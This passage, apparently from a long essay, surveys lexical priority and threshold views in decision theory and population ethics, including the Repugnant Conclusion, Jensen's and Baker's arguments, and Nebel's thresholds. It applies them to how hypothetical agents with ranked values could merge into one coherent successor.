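Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, uses stochastic dominance instead of expected value. One option stochastically dominates another if, for each level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Tarsney argues that a rational agent never chooses a dominated option, and tentatively suggests that this is the only requirement of rational choice under uncertainty.

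Suppose you have tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. You rank keeping a promise above everything else and breaking one below everything else. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. When the chance that you promised is 50%, painting dominates because it is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 50% chance of that, and both have a 50% chance of being worth at least 20. When the chance that you promised is 49%, the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20 and painting only 49%, so neither dominates and you may go to the game.

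This gives a reason for setting the threshold at 50%, whereas other threshold views seem arbitrary. It would also let A's second-tier priorities affect A's choices. Suppose A can choose either Q for certain or a tiny chance of P with R otherwise. Neither option dominates, so A may take Q.

But 50% is a lenient threshold. A judge could punish a defendant who had a 49% chance of being innocent, unless some further principle forbade it. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) shows that dominance is more demanding when an agent is also uncertain about other things that affect the value of its options. With enough of this background uncertainty, dominance supports most of the plausible conclusions of expected-value reasoning. The uncertainty can also bring the threshold for breaking a moral rule arbitrarily close to zero, but then the agent again decides almost everything by its top priority.

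For the two skiers, Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately and denying that the pair has any further moral status. You may then shoot both, even with a single bullet, because you are still making two decisions. But if you can only shoot both or neither, you face one decision, and you may not shoot, because the combined risk is too high. Whether you may fire the same bullet at the same two people therefore depends on whether you could have shot them separately. Tarsney accepts that this is extremely counterintuitive.

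Tarsney also explains why a view of this kind must draw an odd line somewhere. Suppose an agent may take a 1% risk of killing one innocent person to save ten others. A thousand agents may then each do so, and it seems that one agent may do so a thousand times. That agent could take all the risks at once, or press one button that combines them. Small steps like these lead to an agent who knowingly kills ten named people to save 10,000. Tarsney thinks the least implausible place to draw the line is between making a thousand choices that one button carries out and making a single choice to press the button.

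### Limiting the lower good

In *Axiological absolutism and risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) defend absolute priorities using ordinary expected utility. Lee-Stronach's thesis describes a model of this kind, in which each additional instance of the lesser good adds less value than the one before. If saving a life is worth 10, the total value of curing headaches can reach 9.9 but never 10, so no number of cured headaches outweighs a life.

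Risks no longer outweigh everything else. Suppose a donation for mosquito nets has only a 1% chance of saving a life, because the nets are probably defective. The donation has an expected value of 0.1, while spending the same money on curing headaches is worth about 5, so the donor should cure headaches.

The difficulty comes with the next donation. If the headaches already cured count, another batch adds only about 0.001, and the donor should now buy nets. If they don't count, the donor should cure headaches again. But then a donor could do more good just by paying in instalments, since the count of cured headaches would restart at zero with each payment. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that the difficulty is general because, given modest further assumptions, the superiority of an important good over a trivial one conflicts with the principle that we may ignore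 people whose welfare and existence our choice doesn't affect.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a similar "smoothed" version of lexical priority. Armstrong doubted that anyone should prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of extending a life by a microsecond to a billion euros of consumption. If *U* has priority over *V*, the agent maximises

*W* = *U* + (*a*/2) tanh(*V*),

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The second term can vary by less than *a*, so a gain of *a* in *U* outweighs any possible gain in *V*, while smaller gains in *U* do not always do so.

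With *a* = 1, *U* = reefs and *V* = energy/10, the values of P, Q and R are 3, about 2.36 and about 2.19, which is A's order. The agent prefers Q to a gamble between P and R unless the chance of P is above about 21%. If *V* is energy itself, this threshold falls to about 0.07%, so the designers have to choose the scale of *V* as well as *a*.

Neither model describes A, because both satisfy the continuity axiom. But as substitutes for A's values, they have an advantage over a heavy weight on reefs, which limits the loss of reefs only if the supply of energy is limited. In Armstrong's formula, the energy term stays between 0 and *a*/2 because energy is never negative. If an agent applies the formula to complete plans, its expected number of reefs is therefore less than *a*/2 below the best possible, however much energy is at stake. With *a* = 0.01, the expected loss is less than 0.005 reefs.

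The drawback is that extra energy hardly matters once there is already a lot of it. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, tanh(*V*) rounds to exactly 1 when *V* is above about 19, so a program could treat 20 units of energy and 20 million as equal. A function that rises more slowly, or a larger unit for *V*, would reduce this problem.

### What remains for a merger

If A and B compare exact expected values, they can focus on reefs and archives when they negotiate. A successor that maximises a weighted sum of reefs and archives will nearly always make the same choices as a pooled successor that also has an energy tier. The exchange rate between the two energy supplies and the arbitrary number *k* in each agent's utility would then have almost no effect. Adding a small, bounded energy term like Armstrong's would let the successor use spare energy sensibly. With *a* = 0.01 and one such term for each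 agent, the weighted total of reefs and archives would fall short of its maximum by less than 0.01. Strong Pareto would still fail for very small probabilities, but neither agent would lose much by its own standards.

Small probabilities also make pooling more attractive than a single ranked list, because ranking second on such a list is little better than ranking last. If reefs came first, the successor would risk every archive for a one-in-100-million chance of saving a reef. Similarly, C would have little reason to join a pooled merger that put its telescope on the second tier.

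Real weights on only reefs and archives are not enough if the top tiers stop affecting the successor's choices. Suppose all the reefs and archives are eventually lost, or become as safe as the successor can make them, and the successor lasts another million years. Without an energy term, it would be indifferent between using its remaining energy and wasting it. The second tier could then govern most of the successor's existence, so the parties should negotiate it carefully if they expect this.

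The lower tiers also matter if the parties want the successor to ignore small risks. The parties would then need to agree on an exchange rate for energy and on a threshold below which a risk is small enough to ignore. Applying the threshold to each choice separately would be dangerous, because a successor that owned everything and acted constantly would accumulate many small risks. If it ignored a one-in-a-million risk of losing a particular reef in each of a million independent choices, the reef would have about a 63% chance of being lost. Applying the threshold to the successor's whole plan would prevent this, but the combined risk would rarely be small enough to ignore, so reefs and archives would again decide almost everything.

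## Lexical superiority and thresholds in ethics

Many philosophers hold moral views with the same structure as the preferences of the invented agents A and B. They think some goods outweigh any amount of certain others, and they have worked out what this implies for populations, whole lives and risky choices. Some soften the priority with a threshold, so that only a large enough gain in the higher good outweighs every loss in the lower one. These views describe in detail the kinds of agents a rival might have to merge with.

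### The Repugnant Conclusion and its relatives

The main reason for adopting lexical views comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes where different numbers of people exist. The simplest theory is totalism, which ranks outcomes by their total well-being. Parfit pointed out in 1984 that totalism seems to imply what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes it as the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. If the ten billion people each have a welfare of 100 and the members of the larger population each have a welfare of 1, totalism ranks the larger population higher once it exceeds a trillion people.

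*Totalism without Repugnance* (Nebel 2022) discusses two similar conclusions. The first, the negative Repugnant Conclusion, is that for any number of horrible lives, some number of lives very nearly worth living would be worse. The second concerns a single life. In 1927, the philosopher John McTaggart accepted that a long enough oyster-like life, with very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain, would be better than a million years of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure. Parfit, quoted in *Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2015), disagreed about a similar case. He thought a century of ecstasy would be better for him than an eternity in which the only good things were muzak and potatoes.

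*Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for …* summarises an article in which 29 economists and philosophers argue that an adequate theory may accept the Repugnant Conclusion. One common defence is that people underestimate how good lives barely worth living are, and that affluent Westerners may have such lives. Nebel replies that this makes the negative conclusion worse. Lives very nearly worth living would then be only slightly worse than those of affluent Westerners, yet enough of them would be worse than billions of lives of constant torture.

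### Welfare with two dimensions

All three conclusions follow if a real number measures well-being, because enough small positive numbers add up to more than any large one. Nebel develops a suggestion by the philosopher James Griffin that well-being may not add up this way. Each life's welfare is a pair of numbers, (important, trivial). The important dimension might include virtue, knowledge and friendship, while the trivial dimension includes only mild sensory pleasures. We add the pairs one dimension at a time and compare the totals lexically.

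| Conclusion | First total | Second total | Verdict for every *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repugnant | 10 billion lives at (10, 50) | *n* lives at (0, 1) | The first is better |
| Negative | 10 billion lives at (−10, −50) | *n* lives at (0, −1) | The first is worse |
| McTaggart's | A million years at (1, 1) | *n* years at (0, 1) | The first is better |

The second total is always 0 on the important dimension, however large *n* is, so this version of totalism avoids all three conclusions. It still ranks outcomes by total well-being, and it combines people's welfare the same way pooling combines A's and B's values.

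Another way to avoid the conclusions is to say that each extra pleasure, or each extra life, adds less value than the one before. Nebel finds this hard to believe, since the second half of the oyster-like life could be exactly like the first. This view also violates separability, the principle that adding the same people to two populations never changes which population is better. Without separability, the value of creating a happy person could depend on how many people live on distant planets.

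The two-dimensional view works only if important goods don't come in tiny amounts. If they do, enough lives at (0.001, 0) are better than ten billion lives at (10, 50), and the Repugnant Conclusion returns on the important dimension. Nebel suggests the dimension might be all or nothing, like being autonomous. Or it might require a combination of goods, such as close relationships, an appreciation of beauty and some accomplishment, so that even the lowest positive level is quite a good life. Jensen (2007), in *Superiority in Value and the Repugnant Conclusion*, is less optimistic, because if a life needs only one important value, realised to the smallest degree, enough such lives outweigh any number of excellent ones. Jensen still finds that rather repugnant. Nebel accepts that the view's success depends on what makes life worth living. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters, and that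 no pleasure has priority over another, can't use it.

### Strong and weak superiority

The idea that some goods outweigh any amount of others is much older than population ethics. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz trace it back at least to the eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson and distinguish two versions. One good is strongly superior to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other. It is weakly superior if some sufficiently large amount of it is better than any amount of the other.

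A lexical order makes important goods strongly superior, so one excellent life is better than any number of lives barely worth living, which Nebel calls "mediocre". Nebel considers this too extreme, and most defenders of lexical views seem to want only weak superiority. They might say that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre ones, but that one excellent life is not.

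Jensen proved that weak superiority implies strong superiority if the ranking of populations is complete, transitive and separable. Under these conditions, if ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre lives, then one excellent life must be better than a million mediocre ones.

1. By completeness, a million mediocre lives are at least as good as one excellent life.
2. Add a million mediocre lives to both sides. By separability, two million mediocre lives are at least as good as one excellent life and a million mediocre ones.
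3. Return to the first step and add one excellent life to both sides. One excellent life and a million mediocre ones are at least as good as two excellent lives.
4. By transitivity, two million mediocre lives are at least as good as two excellent lives.
5. Repeating these steps shows that *n* million mediocre lives are at least as good as *n* excellent lives. So 10¹⁶ mediocre lives are at least as good as ten billion excellent ones, which contradicts the original assumption.

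Jensen published the result again in *Millian Superiorities and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2008). Anyone who wants weak superiority without strong superiority must give up completeness, transitivity or separability, and few philosophers are willing to give up transitivity.

Jensen shows that if we give up separability, the total value of mediocre lives must have an upper limit, however many there are. Suppose each excellent life adds 10 units of value, while one, two, three and four mediocre lives have total values of 8, 12, 14 and 15, and the total approaches 16 as more are added. Two mediocre lives (12) are then better than one excellent life (10), but no number of mediocre lives is better than two excellent lives (20).

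In this case, weak superiority implies little about how good each life is. If lives of a third kind always add 1 unit each, 16 of them are better than any number of mediocre lives, even though a single such life is far worse than a single mediocre life. Jensen also objects that when two people have the same welfare, concern for their good gives no reason to count one for less than the other.

### Nebel's lexical thresholds

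Nebel keeps separability and transitivity but gives up completeness, so some populations can be incomparable. An example with two Beatles albums supports this idea. Neither *Revolver* nor *Rubber Soul* seems better than the other. If they were equally good, adding a great song to *Revolver* would make it better than *Rubber Soul*, but adding the song need not have that effect. So the albums seem incomparable rather than equal.

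Suppose population X has total welfare (*i*ₓ, *t*ₓ) and population Y has (*i*ᵧ, *t*ᵧ). On Nebel's lexical-threshold view, X is at least as good as Y if and only if

1. *i*ₓ − *i*ᵧ > Δ, or
2. *i*ₓ ≥ *i*ᵧ, and either *t*ₓ ≥ *t*ᵧ or (*i*ₓ − *i*ᵧ)/(*t*ᵧ − *t*ₓ) > Δ/δ.

An important gain larger than the lexical threshold, Δ, outweighs every possible trivial loss. With Δ alone, a smaller important gain could not outweigh even the loss of one short oyster-like life. The second threshold, δ, corrects this by setting an exchange rate, so that a smaller gain outweighs a trivial loss if the ratio of gain to loss is greater than Δ/δ.

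For example, suppose Δ is 10, δ is 100, an excellent life is (1, 0) and a mediocre life is (0, 1).

| Number of excellent lives | Better than | Incomparable with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 9 mediocre lives | 10 or more |
| 5 | Up to 49 mediocre lives | 50 or more |
| 10 | Up to 99 mediocre lives | 100 or more |
| 11 | Any number of mediocre lives | None |

On this view, 11 excellent lives outweigh any number of mediocre ones, but one excellent life does not. This makes excellent lives weakly but not strongly superior, which is enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

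Nebel proves that any transitive and separable view that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion must hold that no number of mediocre lives is better than even one excellent life. If a million mediocre lives were better than one excellent life, then by the reasoning in Jensen's proof, *n* million mediocre lives would be better than *n* excellent lives.

Nebel thinks the result is easier to accept when we consider what people ought to do. Suppose an act is wrong only if some alternative is better. If we can either spare a prisoner a few hours of torture or cure a huge number of minor headaches, the options may be incomparable, in which case either choice is permissible. But if we can spare the prisoner a year of torture, we must do so, however many headaches we could cure instead. Strong superiority would require us to help the prisoner in both cases.

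This view depends on incomparability, but in a note to the chapter Nebel reports later coming to have "serious doubts" about whether incomparability is possible. If it isn't, Jensen's argument applies again, and a totalist who accepts transitivity and separability must choose between strong superiority and the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Thresholds under risk

Nebel considers risk the most serious problem for lexical views and responds to Huemer's trilemma by applying the formula to expected amounts of important and trivial welfare.

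Suppose a donor can support either an art school, which has a probability *p* of producing 20 units of important welfare, or a charity that is certain to give lollipops to millions of people. With Δ = 10, the donor must support the school if *p* is above one half, because the school's expected gain in important welfare, 20*p*, then exceeds Δ. If *p* is lower, the donor still never has to choose the charity, but may do so if it can supply enough lollipops, because the two options are then incomparable.

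Now suppose there are two art schools, each with a 45% chance of success. Each offers an expected gain of 9, below the threshold, but together they offer 18. Supporting both is better than spending all the money on lollipops, although neither school alone has to take priority over lollipops. Nebel denies that this is absurd. Someone who promised to give two children a cookie each, and has already eaten one, may do no further wrong by eating the other. The formula seems even more lenient than Nebel suggests, because it also permits the donor to split the money between one school and the lollipops, if that is possible. Supporting both schools would add only 9 expected units of important welfare, so the donor only has to support at least one.

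This improves on the thresholds that Huemer criticised, which require the donor to reject each school separately yet support both together. But an agent that considers its choices one at a time could repeatedly give up 9 expected units of important welfare and end up with far less than it could have had. The view also violates strong independence, because an important gain of 11 outweighs a trivial loss of a million, but a 50% chance of that gain does not outweigh a 50% chance of that loss.

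One could object that the view is too permissive, since it permits the donor to support the school even if its chance of success is one in a trillion. Nebel replies that tiny probabilities also cause trouble for ordinary expected-value reasoning. Suppose we must choose whether a demon tortures 10³⁰¹ people or tosses a coin until it lands heads, up to a maximum of *n* tosses. If the first heads comes on toss *m*, the demon tortures 2ᵐ people, and if all *n* tosses land tails, it tortures 2ⁿ⁺¹. The coin leads to fewer victims unless it lands tails about a thousand times in a row. But each possible toss adds 1 to the expected number of victims, so if *n* is large enough, expected-value reasoning requires us to choose the torture of 10³⁰¹ people.

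This reply leaves some problems with risk unsolved. Gustaf Arrhenius proved several theorems showing that no theory of population ethics can satisfy a set of plausible conditions. Lexical views escape these theorems by denying that a finite number of slight drops in welfare can lead from a very good life to a very bad one. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* (Thornley 2021) reworks the theorems for risky choices so that lexical views don't escape them.

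### The sequence argument

The most common objection to lexical views is that lives differ by degrees. A chain of lives could start with a wonderful life and end with one barely worth living, with each life almost the same as the one before except for, say, one extra second of pain. A large enough increase in population seems able to make up for each slight loss. If doubling the population is always enough, ten billion wonderful lives are worse than twenty billion of the next kind, and after a hundred steps the population is about 10⁴⁰. By transitivity, enough lives at the end of the chain are better than the ten billion at the start, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

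A lexical view has to reject one of these steps. If all populations are comparable, some number of lives of one kind in the chain must be better than any number of lives of the next kind. Jensen's argument then implies that a single life must be better than any number of lives that have just one more second of pain.

One reply is that a small difference in experience can be a large difference in value. The extra second might remove the last trace of meaning or autonomy, so that the important dimension falls to zero. Thornley, in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, argues that this only hides the difficulty, because the two lives are still almost identical when described without evaluative terms, and one still outweighs any number of the other.

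Nebel's view offers a second reply. If some populations are incomparable, no life has to be better than any number of lives of the next kind. At some point in the chain, however, adding lives of the next kind can make the larger population incomparable with a single life of the kind before, but never better than it. Thornley, drawing on work by Toby Handfield and Wlodek Rabinowicz, calls this "radical" incomparability and contrasts it with ordinary cases. Suppose one job requires one more minute of work a week than another. A higher salary for the longer job might make the two incomparable, but a still higher one would make the longer job better.

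Nebel also compares the sequence argument to the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but removing enough grains does. Similarly, one extra second of pain never seems to make an excellent life less than excellent, though not every life in the chain is excellent. The boundary is vague, and so are the values of Δ and δ. Nebel adds that other vague conditions, such as whether someone consented freely, matter greatly in ordinary morality.

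This explains why the priority doesn't seem to begin at any particular step. But according to Thornley, Handfield and Rabinowicz object that if all populations are comparable, some life still outweighs any number of slightly worse ones, even if it is indeterminate which life. The break is still just as large, even though vagueness makes it hard to locate.

### A similar problem for ordinary totalism

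Thornley argues that giving up lexical priority does not avoid the problem. His example starts with a long, turbulent life whose joys just outweigh its miseries, followed by a chain of lives that each contain one more second of pain than the life before. The last life in the chain is bad. Ordinary totalism implies that any number of good lives is better than any number of bad ones. By the same reasoning as before, if all populations are comparable, one life in the chain must be better than any number of lives with an extra second of pain, and this happens at the point where lives stop being good.

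A totalist could reply that there is no sharp line between good and bad lives. Some lives might be neither good nor bad, nor exactly neutral, so that adding one makes a population incomparable with what it was before. Thornley shows that this has strange results too. Suppose that if two populations are incomparable and we slightly improve or worsen one life in the first, we can keep them incomparable by adding enough of these in-between lives to the second. We can start with in-between lives and improve them step by step until they form a population better than any heaven we describe, or worsen them until they are worse than any hell. So some number of in-between lives is neither worse than the heaven nor better than the hell.

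Thornley concludes that the sequence argument gives little reason to prefer ordinary totalism. This seems right about abrupt breaks in general, since nearly everyone accepts one somewhere. But a break between good and bad lives is less surprising than one between two good lives, and lexical views require both kinds of break.

### The Repugnant Elitist Conclusion

Lexical views also need an account of how good and bad lives combine. In *Non-Archimedean population axiologies* (*Economics and Philosophy*), Baker (2025) argues that their accounts are unacceptable. Baker assumes transitivity and separability, and that adding a good life always makes a population better and adding a bad one always makes it worse. Baker then compares heavenly, barely good, barely bad and hellish lives.

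1. Enough barely bad lives are worse than any given number of hellish lives. Baker supports this with a chain that leads from a long life of agony to one second of barely noticeable pain. Each step shortens the life by half a second or makes the pain slightly milder, and Baker finds it incredible that any single step could be a lexical break.
2. Some number of heavenly lives, *t*, is better than any number of barely good lives. This is the lexical view of good lives.
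3. Enough barely good lives outweigh any given number of barely bad lives. Since *t* heavenly lives are better than those barely good lives, they too outweigh any number of barely bad lives.
4. By the first step, *t* heavenly lives must also outweigh any number of hellish lives.

A population with *t* heavenly lives would therefore be good no matter how many people lived in hell. Baker calls this the Repugnant Elitist Conclusion and takes it to refute the view.

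The problem arises when only good lives have an important dimension. Suppose a heavenly life is (1, 0) and a hellish one is (0, −1000), with the important dimension first. The total for *t* heavenly and *n* hellish lives is (*t*, −1000*n*), which a lexical order ranks above (0, 0) however large *n* is. On Nebel's view, horrible lives are negative on the important dimension. If a hellish life is (−1, 0), it cancels out a heavenly one, and the Repugnant Elitist Conclusion does not follow.

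This symmetrical view has to reject Baker's first step and accept a break in the chain of painful lives. It also has the milder elitist implication that a population of one heavenly life and any number of barely bad lives can never be bad. With the thresholds used earlier and a barely bad life at (0, −1), a world with one heavenly life and ten or more barely bad lives is incomparable with an empty world, while 11 heavenly lives make a world good regardless of the number of barely bad lives. Baker thinks a population of one heavenly life and ten trillion barely bad ones would clearly be bad.

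A lexical view could instead give priority only to avoiding hellish lives. A population with enough hellish lives would then be bad, however many heavenly lives it contained. Baker finds this more plausible than the elitist conclusion, but points out that the future will probably contain many hellish lives. On this view, immediate and painless extinction would be better in expectation.

Baker's case is strongest against views that give priority only to the best lives. The case against the symmetrical view, which Baker considers the most plausible lexical option, depends mainly on the sequence argument and intuitions about very large numbers. Baker also argues that ordinary totalism is much simpler, which could decide the matter if both theories have counterintuitive results.

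### Lexical views about extreme suffering

Many people who doubt that some pleasures outweigh all others still think that torture is worse than any number of mild headaches. The philosopher Simon Knutsson finds such claims plausible and lists several others who have defended them, including Justin Klocksiem, who proposes an absolute threshold between discomfort and genuine pain. Vinding (2022) explains in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* that intensity can rise gradually across this threshold even though value changes abruptly.

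In Vinding's simple model, discomfort activates one neural circuit and genuine pain activates a second. When the second circuit first becomes slightly active, the change is tiny, but it adds a new dimension of badness. Vinding compares this to the step from a neutral experience to a slightly unpleasant one. Most theories already accept a lexical break there, since no number of neutral moments is worse than one unpleasant moment.

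The position of the threshold matters. If suffering adds up and all outcomes are comparable, Jensen's argument implies that a moment of the mildest genuine pain is worse than any amount of discomfort, which is hard to believe. A threshold at unbearable suffering is more plausible. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Clarifying lexical thresholds* suggests basing it on what the sufferer can bear or would consent to, rather than on the intensity of the pain. A constant pain might become unbearable over time, and it would take priority only then.

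*Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Vinding, 2020) uses a theorem by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz to avoid a sharp threshold. Suppose that three seconds of torture are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one or two seconds are not. We can then form a chain that starts with one stubbed toe and continues with one, two and three seconds of torture. Enough repetitions of each item are worse than the next item, but no number of stubbed toes is worse than three seconds of torture. The end of the chain is therefore lexically worse than the beginning, although no item is lexically worse in the strong sense than the one before it. In *Millian Superiorities*, Rabinowicz and Arrhenius conclude that such chains must still contain some abrupt breaks, but that the breaks are less drastic than people had thought. In Vinding's chain, torture is still lexically worse than stubbed toes in the weak sense.

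Since this view keeps completeness and transitivity, it has to give up separability. Suppose each second of torture has a badness of 10, while the total badness of stubbed toes approaches a limit of 25. Enough stubbed toes are worse than two seconds of torture, but no number of them is worse than three seconds. If people have already stubbed their toes a billion times, the total may be so close to 25 that another billion would add almost nothing. Preventing one second of torture would then matter more than preventing a billion further stubbed toes, although the opposite might have been true if no one had stubbed a toe before.

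Vinding's later essay suggests that the badness might level off only in comparisons with worse kinds of pain, so that each stubbed toe counts equally when we compare stubbed toes with each other. But whether a second of torture is worse than another billion stubbed toes would still depend on how many stubbed toes there had already been.

Vinding prefers a different approach, based on Knutsson's work, in which one pain can be lexically worse than another to a degree between 0 and 1. In a chain of 101 pains, for example, each might be lexically worse than the next to a degree of 0.01. If the degrees add up, the first pain is lexically worse than the last to a degree of 1, even though no single step is a sharp break. But the first pain is lexically worse than the middle one to a degree of only 0.5, so an agent choosing between one instance of the first and a million of the middle one would need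 a further rule for how to act on that degree.

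## Merging agents whose priorities have thresholds

Of these ethical views, Nebel's is the easiest to turn into an agent because it comes with a formula. Suppose an agent S uses the formula to rank options that consist of two numbers, units of severe suffering averted and units of mild happiness. S has a lexical threshold Δ of 10 and a second threshold δ of 100. A rival agent T values only mild happiness and has an ordinary real-valued utility.

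For S, averting 4 more units of suffering outweighs a loss of 30 units of happiness, because 4/30 is greater than Δ/δ, which is 0.1. Averting 4 more units is incomparable with a loss of 50 units of happiness, because 4/50 is less than 0.1. Averting 12 more units outweighs any loss of happiness, because 12 is greater than Δ.

S never prefers the option that averts less suffering. Extra happiness can at most make the two options incomparable. These gaps in S's preferences seem to leave room for T's.

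### A merger with cyclic preferences

A natural merger follows S wherever S has a preference and T everywhere else, but this fails with only three options: X = (12, 0), Y = (6, 500) and Z = (0, 1000).

| Options | S's view | T's view | Successor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Z | X is better (12 is above Δ) | Z is better | X |
| Z and Y | Incomparable (6/500 is below 0.1) | Z is better | Z |
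| Y and X | Incomparable (6/500 is below 0.1) | Y is better | Y |

The successor prefers X to Z, Z to Y, and Y to X, although neither S nor T has cyclic preferences.

In *Database Querying under Changing Preferences*, Chomicki calls this kind of merger "prioritized composition" and studies it as a way to revise a user's search preferences. When two rankings don't conflict, one can combine them and fill in the rest by transitivity. For example, a buyer who prefers newer cars of the same make, and Volkswagens to other cars of the same year, should also prefer a 2002 Volkswagen to a 1997 Kia. But S and T conflict over X and Z. Giving S priority settles the direct comparison between them, but T ranks Z above Y and Y above X, so transitivity puts Z back above X.

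*Consistency of Social Decision Problem on Lexicographic Composition Approach* (Sakamoto, 2012) shows that cycles can arise when an incomplete ranking comes first, but not when a complete one does. If T came first and S only broke T's ties, the successor would be coherent. But it would accept any amount of severe suffering for one more unit of happiness, so S would have little reason to join.

A trader could exploit the cyclic successor without charging a fee. Suppose the successor starts with (20, 1000), and the trader offers (11, 1100). S finds these incomparable, because 9/100 is below 0.1, so T decides and the successor accepts. It then accepts (2, 1200) for the same reason. Finally, the trader offers (13, 0). This averts 11 more units of suffering, which for S outweighs any loss of happiness, so the successor accepts again. It now averts 7 fewer units of suffering and has 1,000 fewer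 units of happiness than at the start, and both S and T would have preferred to keep the original option.

A successor that foresaw all three offers could refuse the first. Foresight doesn't help when X, Y and Z are available at the same time, because whichever option the successor picks, it prefers one of the others.

### What a transitive successor gives up

Requiring the successor to be transitive creates a different problem for S. S finds Z and Y incomparable, and T prefers Z to Y. Since neither party ranks Z below Y, strong Pareto requires the successor to prefer Z to Y. By the same reasoning, it must prefer Y to X. Transitivity then requires it to prefer Z to X, which overrules S's only preference among the three, for X over Z.

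S can lose any amount of its top priority in this way. If each unit of suffering no longer averted brings at least 10 units of happiness, we can divide the loss into steps of at most 10 units, and S has no preference about any single step. A weighted sum therefore satisfies strong Pareto only if a unit of suffering averted counts for less than 10 units of happiness. With a weight of 5, X scores 60, Y scores 530 and Z scores 1,000. This successor is coherent, but S's threshold has no effect on it.

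McCarthy and colleagues use a narrower version of strong Pareto, which applies here only if every party ranks Z at least as high as Y. S does not, but their condition P4 still forbids the successor to rank Y at least as high as Z, or X at least as high as Y. A successor that can compare all options must then rank Z above Y and Y above X, with the same result as before. To satisfy all four of their conditions, remain transitive and keep X above Z, the successor must leave some options incomparable.

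### The failure of independence

The theorem of McCarthy and colleagues, which represents a merged agent by a sum of vectors, also requires each party to satisfy strong independence, which S violates. Because S prefers X to Z, independence requires it to prefer an even mixture of X and Z to Z alone. But the mixture has the same expected vector as Y, (6, 500), which S finds incomparable with Z. S prefers a lottery between X and Z to Z for certain only if the chance of X is above 5/6, because the lottery otherwise averts at most 10 expected units of suffering.

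In an ordered vector space, half of an improvement is always an improvement. S considers a change of (12, −1000) an improvement, but it has no preference about half that change, (6, −500). The vector-space theorem therefore does not apply to S.

Different values of Δ and δ would not help, because independence rules out lexical thresholds for any agent that compares expected amounts. Suppose that averting 12 units of suffering outweighs any loss of happiness. Independence then requires a one-in-a-thousand chance of averting 12 units to outweigh a one-in-a-thousand chance of any loss. The loss can be as large as we like, so averting 0.012 expected units must outweigh any expected loss. Repeating the argument with smaller chances removes the threshold. An agent can satisfy independence with a strict lexical order, or with an exchange rate and no threshold, but not with a threshold like S's.

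The failure of independence gives a trader another way to exploit the natural merger. Suppose the successor has X, and the trader offers to swap it for a fair coin toss between X and Z. S has no preference and T likes the extra expected happiness, so the successor accepts. If the successor gets Z, the trader offers to swap it for X minus 100 units of happiness. S would give up any amount of happiness to avert 12 more units of suffering, so the successor accepts again. It ends up with either X or X minus 100 units of happiness, when it could have kept X.

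### Leaving some options incomparable

The simplest repair is to let the successor rank X above Z and leave Y incomparable with both. The priority operator "but" has this effect. It would let T decide only when S is indifferent. S is indifferent between two options only if they match on both suffering and happiness, and then T is indifferent too. So "S *but* T" is just S's own ranking.

T's influence depends instead on what the successor does when options are incomparable. If it tosses a coin between X and Y, T expects 250 units of happiness, half of what it would get from Y. The toss could lead to 6 fewer units of suffering being averted, but S has no preference between X and Y.

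The larger risk for S is a series of such choices. A successor that freely swaps incomparable options could move from (20, 1000) to (11, 1100) and then to (2, 1200), which S ranks below (20, 1000). Nebel mentions a similar case, the philosopher Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who earns $10,000 for every barely noticeable increase in pain that he accepts. Accepting each increase may be rational even though accepting enough of them is not.

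The successor could avoid this by never accepting an option that S ranks below one it has already given up. It could then move to (11, 1100) but no further. It would need to remember what it had given up, and two successors with identical values could make different choices because they had received different offers.

T would lose more if the gaps were filled in. By Jensen's argument, if a complete, transitive and separable ranking keeps all of S's preferences, averting any amount of suffering must outweigh any amount of happiness. The successor would then have a strict lexical order with suffering first, and T's preferences would matter only when two options averted exactly the same amount of suffering.

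### Letting T choose from S's shortlist

The successor could instead choose in two stages. It first removes every option that S ranks below another available option, then uses T to pick from the rest. With X, Y and Z available, it removes Z because S ranks X above Z, then picks Y because T ranks Y above X.

*Lexicographic compositions of multiple criteria for decision making* (Houy and Tadenuma, 2009) compares this two-stage procedure with combining the criteria into one ranking and then choosing the best option. For S and T, the combined ranking is cyclic and has no best option, while the two-stage procedure always finds one on a finite menu.

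Suppose the successor has 50 units of a resource, each of which can either avert one unit of suffering or produce 100 units of happiness. S removes every plan that averts fewer than 40 units of suffering, because the plan (50, 0) is better by more than Δ. The remaining plans are incomparable for S, so T picks (40, 1000). This plan averts 10 fewer units of suffering than S could have averted alone, and produces a fifth of the happiness T could have produced alone. If the successor had 5,000 units of the resource, T would still get only 1,000 of a possible 500,000 units of happiness. If each unit of the resource produced only 5 units of happiness, S would rank (50, 0) above every other plan and T would get nothing.

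The drawback is that the successor's choice depends on options it doesn't take. If only Y and Z are available, both stay on the shortlist and T picks Z. Adding X makes the successor switch from Z to Y. Anyone who can add or remove options can therefore influence the result. S would want the successor to keep looking for plans that avert more suffering, even ones it would never carry out, and T would want it to stop.

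The procedure also fails if the successor applies it to one offer at a time. With only two options available, it makes the same choices as the natural merger, so the successor would still accept the trader's three swaps. If the successor instead considers complete plans, including every sequence of swaps it could make, S removes (2, 1200) and (13, 0) because both are worse than keeping (20, 1000). T then picks (11, 1100), and the successor stops after one swap. To plan this way, the successor must know what offers are coming.

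### Slack on the top tier

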